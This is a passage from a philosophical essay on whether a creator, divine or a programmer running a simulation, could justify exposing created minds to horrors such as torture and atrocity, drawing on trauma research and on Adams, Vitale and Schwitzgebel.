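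Newer research has improved the comparisons. Keller, Savitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Mental illness severity and characteristics among holocaust survivor immigrants*, compare survivors who moved to Israel with both other immigrants and native Israelis, which helps separate the effects of the Holocaust from those of emigration. On more recent victims, however, Sisenop, Chatarajupalli and colleagues (2025), in *Human rights violations are associated with forcibly displaced population's mental health*, say that little is still known about how human rights violations affect the mental health of people forced from their homes.

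Some evidence also suggests that survivors can recover with help. A review cited in the Kurdistan trial found 40 studies of treatments for survivors of torture and other systematic violence, with effect sizes for PTSD ranging from 0.51 to 3.46. Only 11 of the 40 were randomised trials, so the largest effects are somewhat doubtful. Hamid, Patel and Williams (2019), in *Psychological, social, and welfare interventions for torture survivors*, call the evidence on treatment mixed. Still, even moderate improvement is hard to reconcile with the view that torture always ruins its victims permanently.

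### Growth after suffering

Psychologists call positive change after a terrible event "post-traumatic growth". If horrors regularly produced it, soul-making justifications would have some support. The most common measure is a questionnaire that asks people how they have changed because of the event, for example whether they now feel closer to others. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018) states that between 58% and 83% of participants report growth when asked this way.

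People are not very good at judging how much an event has changed them. To say whether it improved her relationships, a survivor has to assess them now, remember how good they were before, and work out how much of the difference is due to the event. Mangelsdorf and colleagues describe a 2009 study in which Patricia Frazier and colleagues checked people's reports of growth against measurements taken over time. Reported growth and measured change were significantly associated in only one of the areas examined, spirituality, and people tended to overestimate how much they had developed. Survivors who do this are not necessarily lying, since believing that something good came out of a disaster may be a way of coping with it.

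Mangelsdorf and colleagues therefore left out studies that asked people to estimate their own change. They combined 122 studies, with 98,436 participants, that had measured the same people at least twice. Self-esteem, relationships and people's sense that they could manage their lives tended to improve after major events, both bad ones and good ones such as getting married or starting a job. The researchers found no general evidence that bad events had a stronger effect, and they found no growth in meaning or spirituality after either kind.

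A defender of soul-making could point out that, in the studies that began after the event, relationships improved more following bad events than good ones. This is plausible, since people often support someone in trouble. But only about a fifth of the studies had a control group, and in most of those, people who had gone through the event did not differ significantly from people who had not. Some of the apparent growth may have come from getting older or other things that happened in the meantime.

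These studies cannot settle the question about horrors. About half of them were medical, and the list of bad events includes rape, combat and captivity in war, but not torture by name. The studies also measured self-esteem and satisfaction with relationships, whereas soul-making is about virtues such as courage and compassion. Finally, an average can hide changes in individuals. If fifty people find more meaning in life after a disaster and fifty others lose the same amount, the average stays the same.

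The research weakens the case for soul-making because it undermines the popular belief that people need suffering to grow. A creator who used survivors' reports to justify a horror would be relying on the least reliable evidence available. And if marriage and a new job can produce similar gains, a creator who wanted those gains would not need disasters, let alone horrors.

### The people who are missing

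Every study of survivors leaves out those who died. Suppose a camp holds 1,000 people and 600 die there. Years later, 300 of the 400 survivors say their lives have been good. Those 300 are 75% of the people a survey could reach, but only 30% of those who entered the camp.

We might ask instead how many kept some sense of meaning for as long as they lived. If the same 300 survivors did, the answer could be anything from 30% to 90%, depending on how many of the 600 who died did too. Even 90% would do little to help a defender of soul-making, since people who die in a camp have no later life in which to use what they learnt.

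The dead probably differed from the survivors in other ways too. Sagi-Schwartz, Bakermans-Kranenburg and colleagues (2013), in *Against All Odds*, studied 55,220 people who had emigrated from Poland to Israel and were between 4 and 20 years old when the war began. The Holocaust survivors among them tended to live longer than the others. In a passage that Pacific Standard quotes, the researchers suggest that the physical or psychological traits that helped some people survive may also have helped them reach old age. The same traits may have helped them rebuild their lives, in which case their success is weaker evidence of how the dead would have managed.

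Levi and Frankl both recognised that survivors' accounts cannot fully represent everyone who was in the camps. Levi wrote that survivors like him were not the true witnesses, because those who had reached the bottom either did not return or returned unable to speak of it. Frankl, despite his confidence in human freedom, said that the best of the prisoners did not come back.

Modern surveys of refugees have a similar gap. Kip, Nickerson and colleagues (2026), in *Mental health of internally displaced persons*, point out that most people forced from their homes remain in their own countries, yet researchers have paid them too little attention. Their meta-analysis helps to correct this, but it could include only people who were still alive at least a month after leaving home. Some samples have the opposite bias, as when researchers recruit torture survivors from clinics and miss those who are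 doing well. For the most lethal horrors, though, leaving out the dead is probably the bigger problem.

### Always, often, or unpredictably

Some survivors in the 2021 study said they were satisfied with their lives. Unless they were all mistaken about themselves, torture and degradation do not always destroy the capacity for meaning.

It is harder to judge whether horrors often destroy the capacity for meaning. Studies show that horrors often cause severe and lasting harm, but hardly any measure this capacity. Levi's testimony makes it reasonable to believe that the camps destroyed it in many people, most of whom died before anyone could study them. For torture that people survive, it is safer to say that it sometimes destroys the capacity.

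The best-supported claim is that no one can know in advance which prisoners will come through. Researchers can identify things that raise the risk, such as repeated trauma, but they cannot confidently predict what will happen to a particular person. The different experiences of Frankl and Améry are a small-scale example.

A ban on torture can be justified without showing that torture ruins every victim. Nearly everyone accepts rules against drunk driving even though most drunk drivers get home safely. A substantial chance of ruin is also enough to make an evil horrendous on Adams's definition, even if some victims recover.

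But uncertainty alone does not justify a ban, since nobody can know in advance that a new job or a broken leg will not ruin a person's life. A ban requires both that the treatment has a substantial chance of doing damage that may never heal and that the creator cannot tell whom it will damage in this way. Torture and severe degradation meet both conditions, but most of the ordinary hardships that soul-making relies on do not meet the first.

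This combination justifies a strong presumption against exposing anyone to a horror for the sake of their character, but not an absolute ban.

### What carries over to artificial minds

None of these numbers carry over directly to simulated inhabitants, because they describe human brains and depend on how people's families and communities treated them afterwards. There is no reason to expect 30% of simulated inhabitants to develop PTSD after a war, or the gap between victims and others to be a fifth of a standard deviation.

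An accurate simulation of a human brain is the easiest case. Whatever makes a human being lose trust or stop responding should have the same effect on a simulated one, and we should expect a similar range of outcomes.

For minds with a different design, it makes more sense to ask which of these mechanisms they share. Scarry's account applies to a mind with limited attention, in which pain can crowd out everything else. Sussman's requires a mind whose feelings can conflict with its commitments, and Améry's requires one that relies on others to respect its boundaries and come to its aid. A conscious machine might have one of these features without the others. It might feel no pain, for example, and still be degraded as the contented slave is, because its designers could build in the belief that it exists for their convenience.

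Of the harms of torture, helplessness probably carries over best to created minds. A human torturer controls a prisoner's body but cannot simply rewrite his loyalties, so he has to force the prisoner to betray his brother. A creator could edit a simulated prisoner so that he no longer cares about his brother. This may involve no suffering and no self-betrayal in Sussman's sense, but it would remove part of what gave the prisoner's life its meaning. The prisoner also could not expect help from inside his world if the person hurting him controls all of it.

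A creator might reply that she could build minds that always recover, so treatment that ruins human lives would not be horrendous for them. Such treatment could still be degrading, and it could still be torment while it lasted. She would also need better evidence of recovery than the minds' own reports, since people overestimate how much they have grown even without being designed to.

Unlike human beings, a simulator could test in advance whether an inhabitant would recover from torture, by copying the inhabitant and torturing the copy first. It would also have a record of everyone who entered the camp, so its evidence wouldn't leave out those who died. But the copy would be as conscious as the original, so the simulator could learn whether the torture was safe only by inflicting it on someone.

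## Taking part in atrocity

If a creator stages a massacre in a computed world, some of the inhabitants have to do the killing, and they are created minds too. If Adams is right that committing a horror, like suffering one, can ruin a person's life, a creator who arranges an atrocity may also ruin the lives of the people who carry it out.

### How doing a horror can ruin a life

Adams (2002), in *Neglected Values, Shrunken Agents, Happy Endings*, calls horrors "levellers" because they threaten the lives of perpetrators and victims alike. Most prisoners in Auschwitz were damaged despite their innocence, and she thinks that guards who never faced a court were damaged too. Both then have to make sense of a life that includes the horror. She finds the old language of stain and shame more useful here than talk of right and wrong. A person can be stained without having done anything wrong, so this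 language suits the father who ran over his son better than the language of guilt does.

Taking part in an atrocity can ruin a perpetrator's life even if he feels no guilt. In her 1989 paper, Adams counts the crucifixion as a defeat not only for Jesus but also for the leaders she holds responsible for it. On her Christian reading, their vocation was to prepare people for the Messiah, and they had him killed. A secular example is a doctor who trained to heal people and later chooses prisoners for the gas chambers. He has done the opposite of what his working life was for, whether or not it troubles him.

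If it does trouble him, he may have what psychologists call moral injury, which is lasting distress from having done, or failed to prevent, a serious wrong. A soldier who has shot a family at a checkpoint might be unable to bear picking up his own daughter. This is one way committing a horror could take away someone's ability to find meaning in life. But a perpetrator who escapes moral injury has still taken part in a horror, as has a victim who escapes affliction.

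This makes it difficult to test Adams's claim by measuring distress. If a survey found little distress among former camp guards, those who minded the work might have left early, or the rest might have become used to it. A high rate of distress would also be hard to interpret, because soldiers who commit atrocities may also have seen their friends die. The studies of Holocaust survivors do not help, since they concern the effects of being persecuted. Adams's claim about the guards is therefore mainly a judgement about what makes a life good.

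Some people will reject that judgement because they think a life is good for a person to the extent that it feels good. Suppose a torturer enjoys his work, retires on a pension and dies at ninety among his grandchildren. On their view, his life was excellent for him, however terrible it was for others. Adams has to deny this. Many would agree with her, since few parents would be happy to learn that their child will grow up to be a contented torturer, and part of their worry would be for the child. Disgust at the man may distort our view of how well off he is, but there still seems to be some reason to doubt that his life was good for him, which is all that the definition requires.

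### Willing, coerced, unwitting and designed perpetrators

People come to take part in atrocities in very different ways, which affects what they could say against a creator who put them there.

A willing perpetrator knows what he is doing and could refuse. Adams does not treat him as merely unlucky. She regards Hitler and Stalin as extremely wicked and accepts that the moral gap between perpetrators and victims is often wide. A perpetrator's deed can be his own fault and also a disaster for him, just as a drunk driver may be to blame for the crash that paralyses him.

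Other perpetrators act under coercion. Primo Levi used the phrase "the grey zone" for the region between the guards and the ordinary prisoners in the Nazi camps. It included prisoners who were victims themselves but harmed other victims by helping to run the camps, for example by keeping order, in return for more food or a little more time alive. Coercion may not completely remove either the horror or the blame. A man who beats his neighbour to save his own life may know that he had almost no choice and still be unable to live with what he did. He may also deserve some blame, because a prisoner forced to beat others can still choose to beat them harder than he has to.

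A ten-year-old boy abducted by an armed group and forced to shoot a neighbour has even less choice, because he is still forming the character he would need to resist. Hadsell (2020), in *Eternal Hell and Impaired Agency*, quotes Adams's view that people face problems before they are mature enough to solve them, and that their poor ways of coping harden into habits. If the boy survives by learning to feel nothing when he shoots, he may still feel nothing at thirty, in which case the hardship will have formed his character for the worse.

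An unwitting perpetrator, like the father in the truck, does not know what he is doing. The creator of a computed world could produce such people in new ways. For example, it could tell an inhabitant that everyone in a town is an unconscious stand-in, let her bomb the town for practice, and then reveal that they were all conscious. She would have done nothing wrong if she had good reason to believe what she was told, but she would have to live with having killed everyone in it.

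A creator could also make a simulated person cruel from the start, perhaps to give a story its camp commandant. Whether the commandant is responsible for what he does depends on what freedom requires. If it requires that he could have acted differently with exactly the same character and history, he may not be free. If it requires only that he understands his actions and acts on his own desires, he is free even though his creator gave him those desires. Adams doubts that human beings have the more demanding kind of freedom and thinks that ordinary blame does not depend on it. On her view, the other inhabitants of the simulation could reasonably blame both the commandant and his creator.

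The creator could avoid harming any perpetrators by making the commandant and his guards unconscious stand-ins. That would be an improvement, but it would not help the prisoners.

### How much blame a person can carry

Adams argues that no human being can be fully responsible for a horror. As Hadsell sets it out, the argument has four steps:

1. People can cause horrors that exceed their ability to experience them.
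2. They cannot adequately conceive of what they cannot experience.
3. The more they are unavoidably unable to conceive of what they are doing, the less responsible they are for it.
4. They therefore cannot be fully responsible for the horrors they cause.

Vitale quotes her example of the Cambodian dictator Pol Pot, whose mind was too small to suffer all the tortures he inflicted on millions of people. He also considers the objection that people who have been through a horror know exactly how bad it is. Following Weil, he answers that a horror destroys the concepts its victims would need to understand it, so nobody can understand it, whether or not they have been through it. This seems exaggerated, as Améry understood his own torture well enough to write about it precisely. But the argument doesn't need this claim, because no one has suffered a million tortures.

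The third step is the weak one. A murderer is fully to blame if he knows his victim wants to live and kills him anyway, even if he doesn't imagine the death from the inside. If a dictator's blame could never exceed the suffering he can adequately conceive of, and he can conceive of the suffering of only ten victims, he would be no more to blame for torturing a thousand people than for torturing ten. Adams could reply that she denies only *full* responsibility, and that the perpetrator still bears a great deal of blame. That claim is more reasonable, but it gives much less reason to shift responsibility to anyone else.

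The argument also has the awkward implication that a programmer cannot be fully responsible for the suffering of a million simulated prisoners, because she cannot experience what they suffer. Vitale wonders whether even God could have a mind large enough to do so. If a guard's limited imagination shifts some of his responsibility to the programmer, her own limited imagination should reduce her share too, and she has nobody to shift it to. It would be more sensible to treat such ignorance as a reason for caution, since someone who knows that she cannot imagine how bad a thing would be has good reason not to do it.

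*Evil, Meaning and Meaning-Makers* treats perpetrators' ability to conceive of their own evils as a challenge for Adams's wider project. The less a torturer understands his deed, the harder it is to see how it could destroy his sense of his own life. Perhaps he will understand it later, as the woman who bombed the town does. If he never understands it, Adams has to rely on the doubts of onlookers.

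### The free-will reply

A defender of free will says that the people who choose to commit atrocities are to blame for them, not whoever created those people. We often reason this way about one another. A shopkeeper who sells an ordinary kitchen knife is not guilty if a customer later stabs someone with it, because the customer freely chose to do it.

Rogers (2002), in *The Abolition of Sin*, criticises Adams from within the Augustinian tradition, which traces evil to the free choices of creatures. According to Adams, Rogers objects that if human beings are like infants before God, they are not competent enough to sin, and there is no real difference between Hitler and Mother Teresa. Adams answers that we have to compare people both with other adults and with God. A grown man is competent by the first standard, and we rightly hold him responsible, although even the most mature person is a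 small child next to God.

She also denies that any particular atrocity had to happen. Creatures like us, living in scarcity, were bound to commit some horrors, but Hitler could have chosen not to build the crematoria. Similarly, in a country with ten million drivers, some will kill people this year, although no particular driver has to. Each careless driver is responsible for his own crash, while those who design the roads and set the speed limits are responsible for how common such crashes are.

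Adams's comparison with infants works better for God than for a programmer, who may be no wiser or kinder than the people in her simulation. But a programmer still controls their circumstances, and two of Adams's other analogies, which Vitale discusses, concern that kind of control. In one, a parent leaves a three-year-old alone in a room full of explosive gas, after telling the child not to touch the brightly coloured knobs on the stove. If the child turns a knob and the room blows up, nearly all the blame is the parent's. This analogy fits the case of the abducted boy well.

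The other analogy is about competent adults. A terrorist announces that he will kill a hundred people if anyone in a certain village wears a red shirt on Tuesday. A villager who knows this and carelessly puts on his favourite red shirt is seriously at fault, but the terrorist is far more so. Vitale adds that the terrorist would still be far more at fault if the threat concerned only Superman, who is very unlikely to slip up, so the greater competence of the person choosing does not absolve the person who made the threat.

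A defender of free will could fairly object that the terrorist does his own killing, whereas in a staged massacre the inhabitants do it. The defender takes this difference to be decisive. Vitale's example of a murderer who bribes someone else to carry out his crime is closer to the staged massacre. The hired killer is fully to blame, but the man who paid him is no less to blame for that, because they don't have to divide a fixed amount of responsibility between them. So we can hold a creator responsible for an atrocity without first showing that the guards are less responsible than they seem.

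The free-will reply therefore partly defends a creator who gave people freedom and hoped they would use it well, though whether such a creator must step in when they don't is a separate question. It does very little to defend one who wanted the atrocity. Like the man who paid the killer, a creator arranges for others to do the harm when it builds a camp, gives the staff a grievance and fills the posts with men who are likely to obey.

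### Remorse and repair

Taking part in atrocity might seem to be the best case for soul-making. A former guard who confesses, testifies against his superiors and spends the rest of his life looking after refugees has grown a great deal. His growth also appears to depend on his part in the atrocity, because he cannot repent of something he has not done.

The guard may be unable to repent, however. *Christ and Horrors Part 2 Horror Defeat* (2007) quotes Adams's view that taking part in a horror can damage a person's agency so badly that "authentic choice" becomes impossible. A guard in that state could not choose to face what he has done. Hadsell thinks God could repair such damage after death without overriding anybody's will, just as long and patient therapy changes people without forcing them. He contrasts this with a mother who tricks her depressed son into seeing a therapist by telling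 him he is going to the dentist. The son then refuses to cooperate.

A programmer could edit the remorse in, which would be easier but much worse. This might count as treatment if the guard had asked for help feeling what he had trained himself not to feel. Otherwise the remorse would be the programmer's work, so it would be odd for her to admire it as his achievement, and odder still to give it as her reason for making him a guard.

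Even genuine remorse is a poor reason for a creator to arrange the crime. Vitale quotes the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's suggestion that God could teach people about evil through vivid and completely convincing nightmares, such as one of being in a concentration camp. A creator could give a callous inhabitant one such dream in which he is a camp guard. He would wake up horrified at himself, and then very relieved. Years of these dreams might amount to torment, so they would have to be limited. But a single night could teach him a lot about what he is capable of without anyone dying.

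The dream would not let him make amends to a real victim, but it is perverse to want a crime to happen so that someone can make amends for it. The guard would presumably see this if his remorse were real. If he told a survivor that the torture had been worthwhile because it had made him kinder, she would rightly conclude that he had not changed much. The value of his growth depends partly on his wishing he had never done what led to it. He could consistently believe that his creator had some other good reason to allow the crime, but he could not accept his own improvement as that reason.

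His recovery also depends on what happens to the people he hurt. Adams imagines perpetrators in the next life weeping with relief because God has enough goodness to compensate their victims and reverse the harm. She seems right that a remorseful person would care about this more than almost anything else. But he cannot compensate the prisoners he killed or reverse what he did to them, and a finite creator may not be able to either.

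Repair can also burden living victims. When the abducted boy comes home, his neighbour's widow may live in the next house, and people may want her to hear his apology and accept him. She may be willing, and it may even help her. But a creator who planned the boy's recovery around her forgiveness would be asking her to complete a lesson for which she has already lost her husband. Adams thinks that victims who have received infinitely more than they could ask for would have no reason to want perpetrators to receive less. A pleasant afterlife on a server is much less than that, and a widow whose creator offered her one might understandably not want to share it with the boy.

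### What the creator does to the perpetrators

A creator who stages an atrocity clearly wrongs the people it coerces or deceives into carrying it out. The abducted boy and the woman who bombed the town have a horror in their lives because somebody used them, and they have a legitimate complaint about this even if they recover.

The commandant whom the creator designed to be cruel is a harder case, because he may like who he is and have no complaint. The creator did not corrupt a decent man, but it gave the commandant a character that would lead him to do terrible things and then put him where he would do them. It could at least have given him nobody to hurt. If doing evil can be bad for the person who does it, the creator has wronged him, however satisfied he is with his life. Someone who thinks that only feelings affect how well a life goes will disagree about the commandant, but not about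 the boy.

A willing perpetrator has the weakest complaint against his creator, but he may still have one. Imagine an undercover police officer who wants to see a murder, so she spends months persuading a bitter man to kill his business partner. The man is guilty, since he could have said no at any time, but she has treated him very badly by working to bring out the worst in him. A creator who sets up a camp to see who will become a guard treats the volunteers in much the same way.

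The victims' claims are still stronger than the perpetrators'. A guard's complaint against his creator does not reduce what he owes the prisoners, and if the creator can heal only some of these people, the prisoners should come first.

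## What a creator's good purpose can excuse

A creator might expose its inhabitants to horrors because it sincerely wants them to become wiser and kinder, rather than out of curiosity or cruelty. According to the argument against soul-making, this good intention makes no difference. Whether that is right depends on how the creator was involved in the horror and what kind of good it was trying to achieve.

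### Causing, permitting and risking

Vitale distinguishes three ways of being responsible for a harm. A person

- causes a harm by voluntarily doing something, knowing that the harm will result if they do it and will not result if they don't;
- permits a harm by voluntarily failing to do something, knowing that the harm will result unless they do it and will not result if they do;
- risks a harm by voluntarily doing or not doing something, knowing that this makes the harm more likely but not certain.

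A programmer who writes a plague into her world causes the deaths she knows will follow. If the virus evolves by itself and she notices in time to delete it but doesn't, she permits the deaths. If she only starts a world in which viruses can evolve, she risks them.

Vitale's definitions differ a little from ordinary speech. We would normally say that a speeding driver caused a crash, but on these definitions he only risked it, because he did not know it would happen. The line between risking and causing is also vague, and Vitale places it very roughly where the harm becomes 60 to 70 per cent likely.

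A programmer can cross this line by rerunning a simulation that always unfolds identically from the same starting point. The first time she runs it, she may not know that it will contain a massacre. If she runs it again, she knows, and so she causes the massacre, even though her action is the same both times.

A creator who risks horrors can also end up permitting them. Vitale argues that God could not merely risk horrors, because even if God does not know in advance what free people will choose, he sees many horrors coming minutes or seconds before they happen and could easily stop them. A simulator who monitors its world closely is in much the same position. One who never looks stays ignorant, but may be to blame for that ignorance. Vitale can set this complication aside because a perfect knower is never ignorant through its own fault. A rule for other creators has to cover blameworthy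 ignorance, or programmers could reduce their responsibility by switching off the monitor.

### Preventing harm and adding benefits

Vitale combines these distinctions with one the philosopher Seana Shiffrin draws between benefits that remove or prevent a harm and "pure benefits", which do neither. Pure benefits include sensual pleasure, extra possessions and an advantage over one's competitors.

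A surgeon may amputate an unconscious patient's leg below the knee, though she cannot consent, if this is the only way to save the rest of the leg. It is much harder to defend putting her through a painful procedure to make her able to run faster or see better than before, even if the improvement benefits her more than the pain harms her. Benefits that avert harm therefore seem to justify inflicting more harm than pure benefits of the same size do.

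Someone might object that missing out on a benefit is itself a harm. On one popular account, an event harms you if it leaves you worse off in some respect than you would have been without it. Vitale replies that if the baseball player Derek Jeter's salary rises from $20 million to $25 million when everyone expected $30 million, this account implies that the pay rise harmed him. This is hard to believe. Vitale holds instead that a harmed person is in a bad condition, not just a worse one than the alternative. A large enough loss can help make a condition bad, as when a Nobel prizewinner declines to average intelligence.

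Causing some pain for a pure benefit can still be justified. Vitale has a quadriplegic friend who cannot communicate, and he takes him swimming even though getting into the pool causes his friend moderate pain. His friend's smile in the water is a good enough reason to take him. But Vitale cannot think of a case where a pure benefit would justify causing someone to suffer a horror.

### Four decisions by parents

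To see what someone in a creator's position may do, Vitale imagines four sets of parents.

| Case | What the parents do | Kind of benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: enhancement surgery | Cause a horror | Pure | Wrong |
| B: contagious enhancement | Permit a horror | Pure | Wrong |
| C: dangerous school | Risk a horror | Pure | Permissible if the risk is reasonable |
| D: two torture devices | Permit a horror | Harm-averting | Permissible |

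In Case A, surgery in early childhood can make a person stronger, more intelligent and more empathetic, with better eyesight. The recovery takes several years and involves some of the worst suffering humans know. Nearly everyone who has had the surgery reasonably judges at the end of their life that they were better off for it. The parents choose it for a child who would have had a full and worthwhile life without it, and Vitale thinks they seriously wrong her.

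This case is close to soul-making, since empathy is part of what the child gains. The parents also have almost everything in their favor that a soul-making creator could have. They mean well, the child who suffers is the one who benefits, and for her the benefit outweighs the suffering.

The parents might say that their daughter will come to accept what they did. Vitale asks us to imagine that Helen Keller's parents deliberately caused her illness because they knew she would later accept it. Her acceptance would hardly excuse them. People have to adjust to what has already happened to them, so their later attitude is a poor guide to what they would have wanted beforehand. The parents in the surgery case might also say that their daughter would have consented if she had been old enough. Vitale doubts there is any fact about whether she would have, because the adult she becomes depends partly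 on whether she has the surgery.

People who think that only the total good in a life matters will reject the verdict. They may have to say that the parents would have been wrong to refuse the surgery. Vitale finds this unacceptable and concludes that people have a right not to suffer horrors, which is separate from their interest in the best life overall.

In Case B, a boy catches the same enhancement from another child at school. His parents could stop it by giving him a pill, but they let it take its course. They wrong him too. Letting something happen may often be less bad than doing it, but this is a weak defence when preventing it takes only a pill. The defence would be no stronger for a simulator who could end a torture by typing one command.

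Case C involves a choice between two schools. One is safe but ordinary. The other is an excellent boarding school where pupils bully younger ones, the pressure makes some pupils depressed, and suicide is not uncommon. The parents choose the boarding school, hoping that their son will do well and that nothing terrible will happen to him. Vitale thinks that this can be permissible if they accept liability for any harm, if the school is a better bet for their son than the alternatives, and if they have no reason to think he would object. (He suspects that parents may sometimes overrule a child who does object.)

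He accepts a low risk of horror even when the rest of the child's life would probably not outweigh it. A moderate risk might be acceptable if the rest of the life would very probably outweigh the horror, but a high risk is never acceptable. Many ordinary decisions, such as letting a child ride a bicycle, would pass this test, but few schools with frequent suicides would.

In Case D, captors have built two torture devices. If the parents do nothing, one device will torture one of their children. If they flip a switch, they will stop that device, but the other will torture the same child or a sibling more severely. The parents do nothing, and Vitale does not blame them. He thinks the case would be harder if they had to carry out the lesser torture themselves.

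From Cases A and B he concludes that it is wrong to cause or permit someone else to suffer a horror for a pure benefit when you have the right to avoid the harm and could easily do so without causing other harm. He leaves open whether there is an exception when the victim's life would otherwise be barely worth living. A creator could not easily use that exception, because it usually has a great deal of control over how good the victim's life would otherwise be.

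Raising a speed limit may look like a counterexample, since officials know that some people will die horribly and the rest will get home a little sooner. Vitale replies that the officials only risk a horror for each driver, because they do not know who will die. He then imagines a reliable "road genie" who gives them the victims' names and addresses. He thinks officials with that list should not raise the limit merely to save travelling time.

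The list would make most officials hesitate, but it is less clear that it should matter so much. Suppose a programmer needs one of her million inhabitants to suffer torture and picks the victim at random. Each inhabitant faces a risk of only one in a million, yet what she does seems no better than deliberately choosing a particular person. Vitale could say that the programmer differs from the officials because people who take permissible risks hope that nobody will come to harm. That may explain our reaction, but then the important question is whether she can reasonably hope that everyone will escape, not whether she knows who the victim will be.

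### Growth as a benefit or a rescue

Making an ordinary, decent person unusually brave seems to be a pure benefit, like improving her eyesight. Vitale classifies Hick's theodicy this way. If God causes horrors so that souls can grow, he acts like the parents in Case A, and if he only permits them, he acts like the parents in Case B.

A defender might reply that a stunted character is a harm. A man who cares about nobody may be cheerful and still be in a bad condition. Swinburne similarly suggests that people who are losing all moral feeling may need a choice with terrible stakes, such as whether to obey an order to kill a Jewish prisoner, because moderate suffering in others no longer moves them. On his account, God gives them such choices in the hope of rescuing them before it is too late.

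Complete indifference to other people is plausibly a harm, but the prisoner is not the person meant to be rescued from it. A surgeon may amputate a patient's leg to save that patient's life, but not to improve another patient's character.

Vitale also points out that Swinburne believes God could have made people perfect from the start. If so, a God who makes people morally weak and then uses horrors to strengthen them is less like a rescuer than a doctor who infects his patients so that he can treat them. Hick's position is slightly better because he thinks God could not create the most valuable kind of goodness ready-made. But he would still have to show that every way of reaching that goodness without horrors was dreadful, which Vitale thinks is very unlikely if God is all-powerful.

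A human creator may not know how to give people good characters directly, so she might have a better claim to be rescuing them. Even then, the harm she prevents has to be worse than the harm she inflicts, and ordinary cowardice or selfishness is far less bad than a horror. Becoming a torturer may be as bad, if taking part in atrocity can ruin the perpetrator's life. So there may be a narrow exception for a boy who will become a torturer unless he first suffers something terrible. But a creator who knew that much about his future could almost certainly find a simpler way to prevent it.

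### Stopping the consequences of wrongdoing

A defender of soul-making could say that most horrors come from the inhabitants' own wrongdoing, which the creator merely allows. The philosopher James Sterba argues that a good creator must still prevent the horrendous consequences of that wrongdoing.

The argument concerns the consequences of choices. A creator could let a man decide to torture a prisoner and walk down to the cell, but jam the lock. The man would still be to blame for his choice, and the prisoner would be safe. Case B supports Sterba here, because the boy's parents wronged him by letting his illness continue, even though they did not start it.

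One reply is that a creator may have no right to intervene. Vitale's principle applies only to people who have the right to prevent the harm. He mentions the view that a single nation should not try to stop every horror, and he notes that someone may have to let a bad thing happen because of a promise not to interfere. A creator might have promised to let the inhabitants of its world run their own affairs.

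This is a reasonable defence of letting them make foolish choices in elections, but a poor one of letting them torture one another. People can usually release us from promises we make to them, and a prisoner about to be tortured would gladly release his creator from a promise not to intervene. The torturer might object, but he has no right to anyone's help in keeping his victim defenceless. The comparison with foreign nations is also weak, because a simulator built the world and keeps it running, so it is already involved in everything that happens there.

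If a creator must normally step in, it needs some further excuse for failing to do so.

### A creator that owes its creatures nothing

Adams thinks the search for God's reasons for allowing horrors is futile, and she denies that God has any moral obligations to us. She argues that mutual rights and obligations require near equals, and that God and human beings are no more equal than human beings and worms, so God cannot wrong us. Vitale notes that few contemporary philosophers of religion agree.

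Even if Adams is right that God has no obligations to creatures, this would not show that God is good. Vitale says that if his nephew cut open mice for fun, we could reasonably conclude that the boy did not love them, whether or not he owed them anything. Adams would not be troubled by this, because she also expects God to make each victim's life a great good to that victim.

A human creator cannot use this excuse. The gap that matters to Adams is between an infinite being and finite ones, and a programmer is finite. As Schwitzgebel points out, the person running a simulation could be a foolish adolescent gamer in his parents' basement. If this gamer simulated an exact copy of his own brother, it would be absurd for him to say that he owed the copy nothing because its brain was running on his computer.

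A machine could be far more intelligent than its inhabitants, but it would still be finite, and we do not think a genius may torture people of ordinary intelligence. A very large difference in ability might justify the machine in overruling its inhabitants on some matters, as adults overrule toddlers, but that difference is hardly a reason to care less about their pain.

Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, suggests that advanced simulators would probably believe they owed their creatures something. He appeals to the expansion of the moral circle, the range of beings whose interests people take into account. If it continues to expand, simulators would most probably regard simulated beings as moral subjects and avoid creating suffering like ours. Facal therefore thinks the evil in our world makes it less likely that we live in a simulation.

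This may be true of most simulators, but one callous simulator is enough to make a terrible world. Facal himself observes that nobody can guarantee that a ban on simulations by advanced civilisations would work. People also do terrible things to those whose moral importance they accept in principle. Simulators who understand that their inhabitants matter will have less excuse for harming them, but they may still do it.

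A creator might instead claim special rights because it looks after its creatures. Swinburne thinks parents may send a child to a school where she will be somewhat unhappy, for the sake of better opportunities later. He concludes that God, who looks after us far more completely than parents do, has the right to let us suffer much more. Vitale agrees that parents may insist on painful braces. But he thinks their right to cause pain for a pure benefit covers only harms far milder than horrors, and that their role gives them a stronger duty to protect the child. This seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a programmer who controls her inhabitants' food, weather and bodies.

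### A creator that cannot intervene

Schwitzgebel describes the possibility of a "pathetic God", a creator that starts its creation, hopes for the best, and then cannot prevent what follows.

An all-powerful God cannot use this excuse. The closest a believer can come is to argue, as Leibniz did, that any improvement would have made things worse somewhere else. Schwitzgebel asks what disaster could have followed if God had cured a three-year-old with Tay-Sachs disease, or at least given the child a quicker death. One might have, but nothing about the case suggests it.

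A simulator could truthfully plead a lack of power to intervene. Schwitzgebel argues that anyone able to build a world can probably adjust it. This is a good point about a world built piece by piece, like a video game level, but a weaker one about a world that grew from a few simple laws. A man who plants a forest cannot stop every fox from killing a rabbit, and a programmer may not know which of the trillions of numbers in her computer represent a prisoner in a cell. These examples show how a creator might lack such power, but they do not refute Schwitzgebel, who claims only that a creator is likely to have it.

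Even this programmer could probably pause the simulation and spend years looking for the prisoner without the inhabitants noticing. If she never found him, she would have to choose between letting the torture continue and leaving everybody suspended forever. She might then be right to restart the simulation. She would not violate Vitale's principle, because she could no longer prevent the horror easily and without causing other harm.

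But this would excuse only what she did after the launch. She also chose to create conscious people she had no way to help, which is like taking children out to sea without life jackets. Schwitzgebel rightly says that a world with billions of suffering people "needs a good user interface".

The same problem arises for natural disasters. Facal discusses the Lisbon earthquake of 1755, which killed around 12,000 people and resulted from movement of the earth's crust. He argues that if such evils follow from the laws of nature, we can direct our complaint at whoever designed those laws. A simulator who cannot stop earthquakes could still have chosen a planet with fewer of them.

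A machine that created minds would usually have a weaker excuse for letting them suffer than a human creator would. One programmer cannot watch over a billion inhabitants, but a machine powerful enough to simulate their minds could probably also check whether any of them were being tortured.

### Goods that we cannot see

Believers sometimes say that God has good reasons for allowing horrors but that we cannot see them. Philosophers call this view sceptical theism. A beginner at chess who sees no point in a grandmaster's sacrifice would be rash to conclude that there is none.

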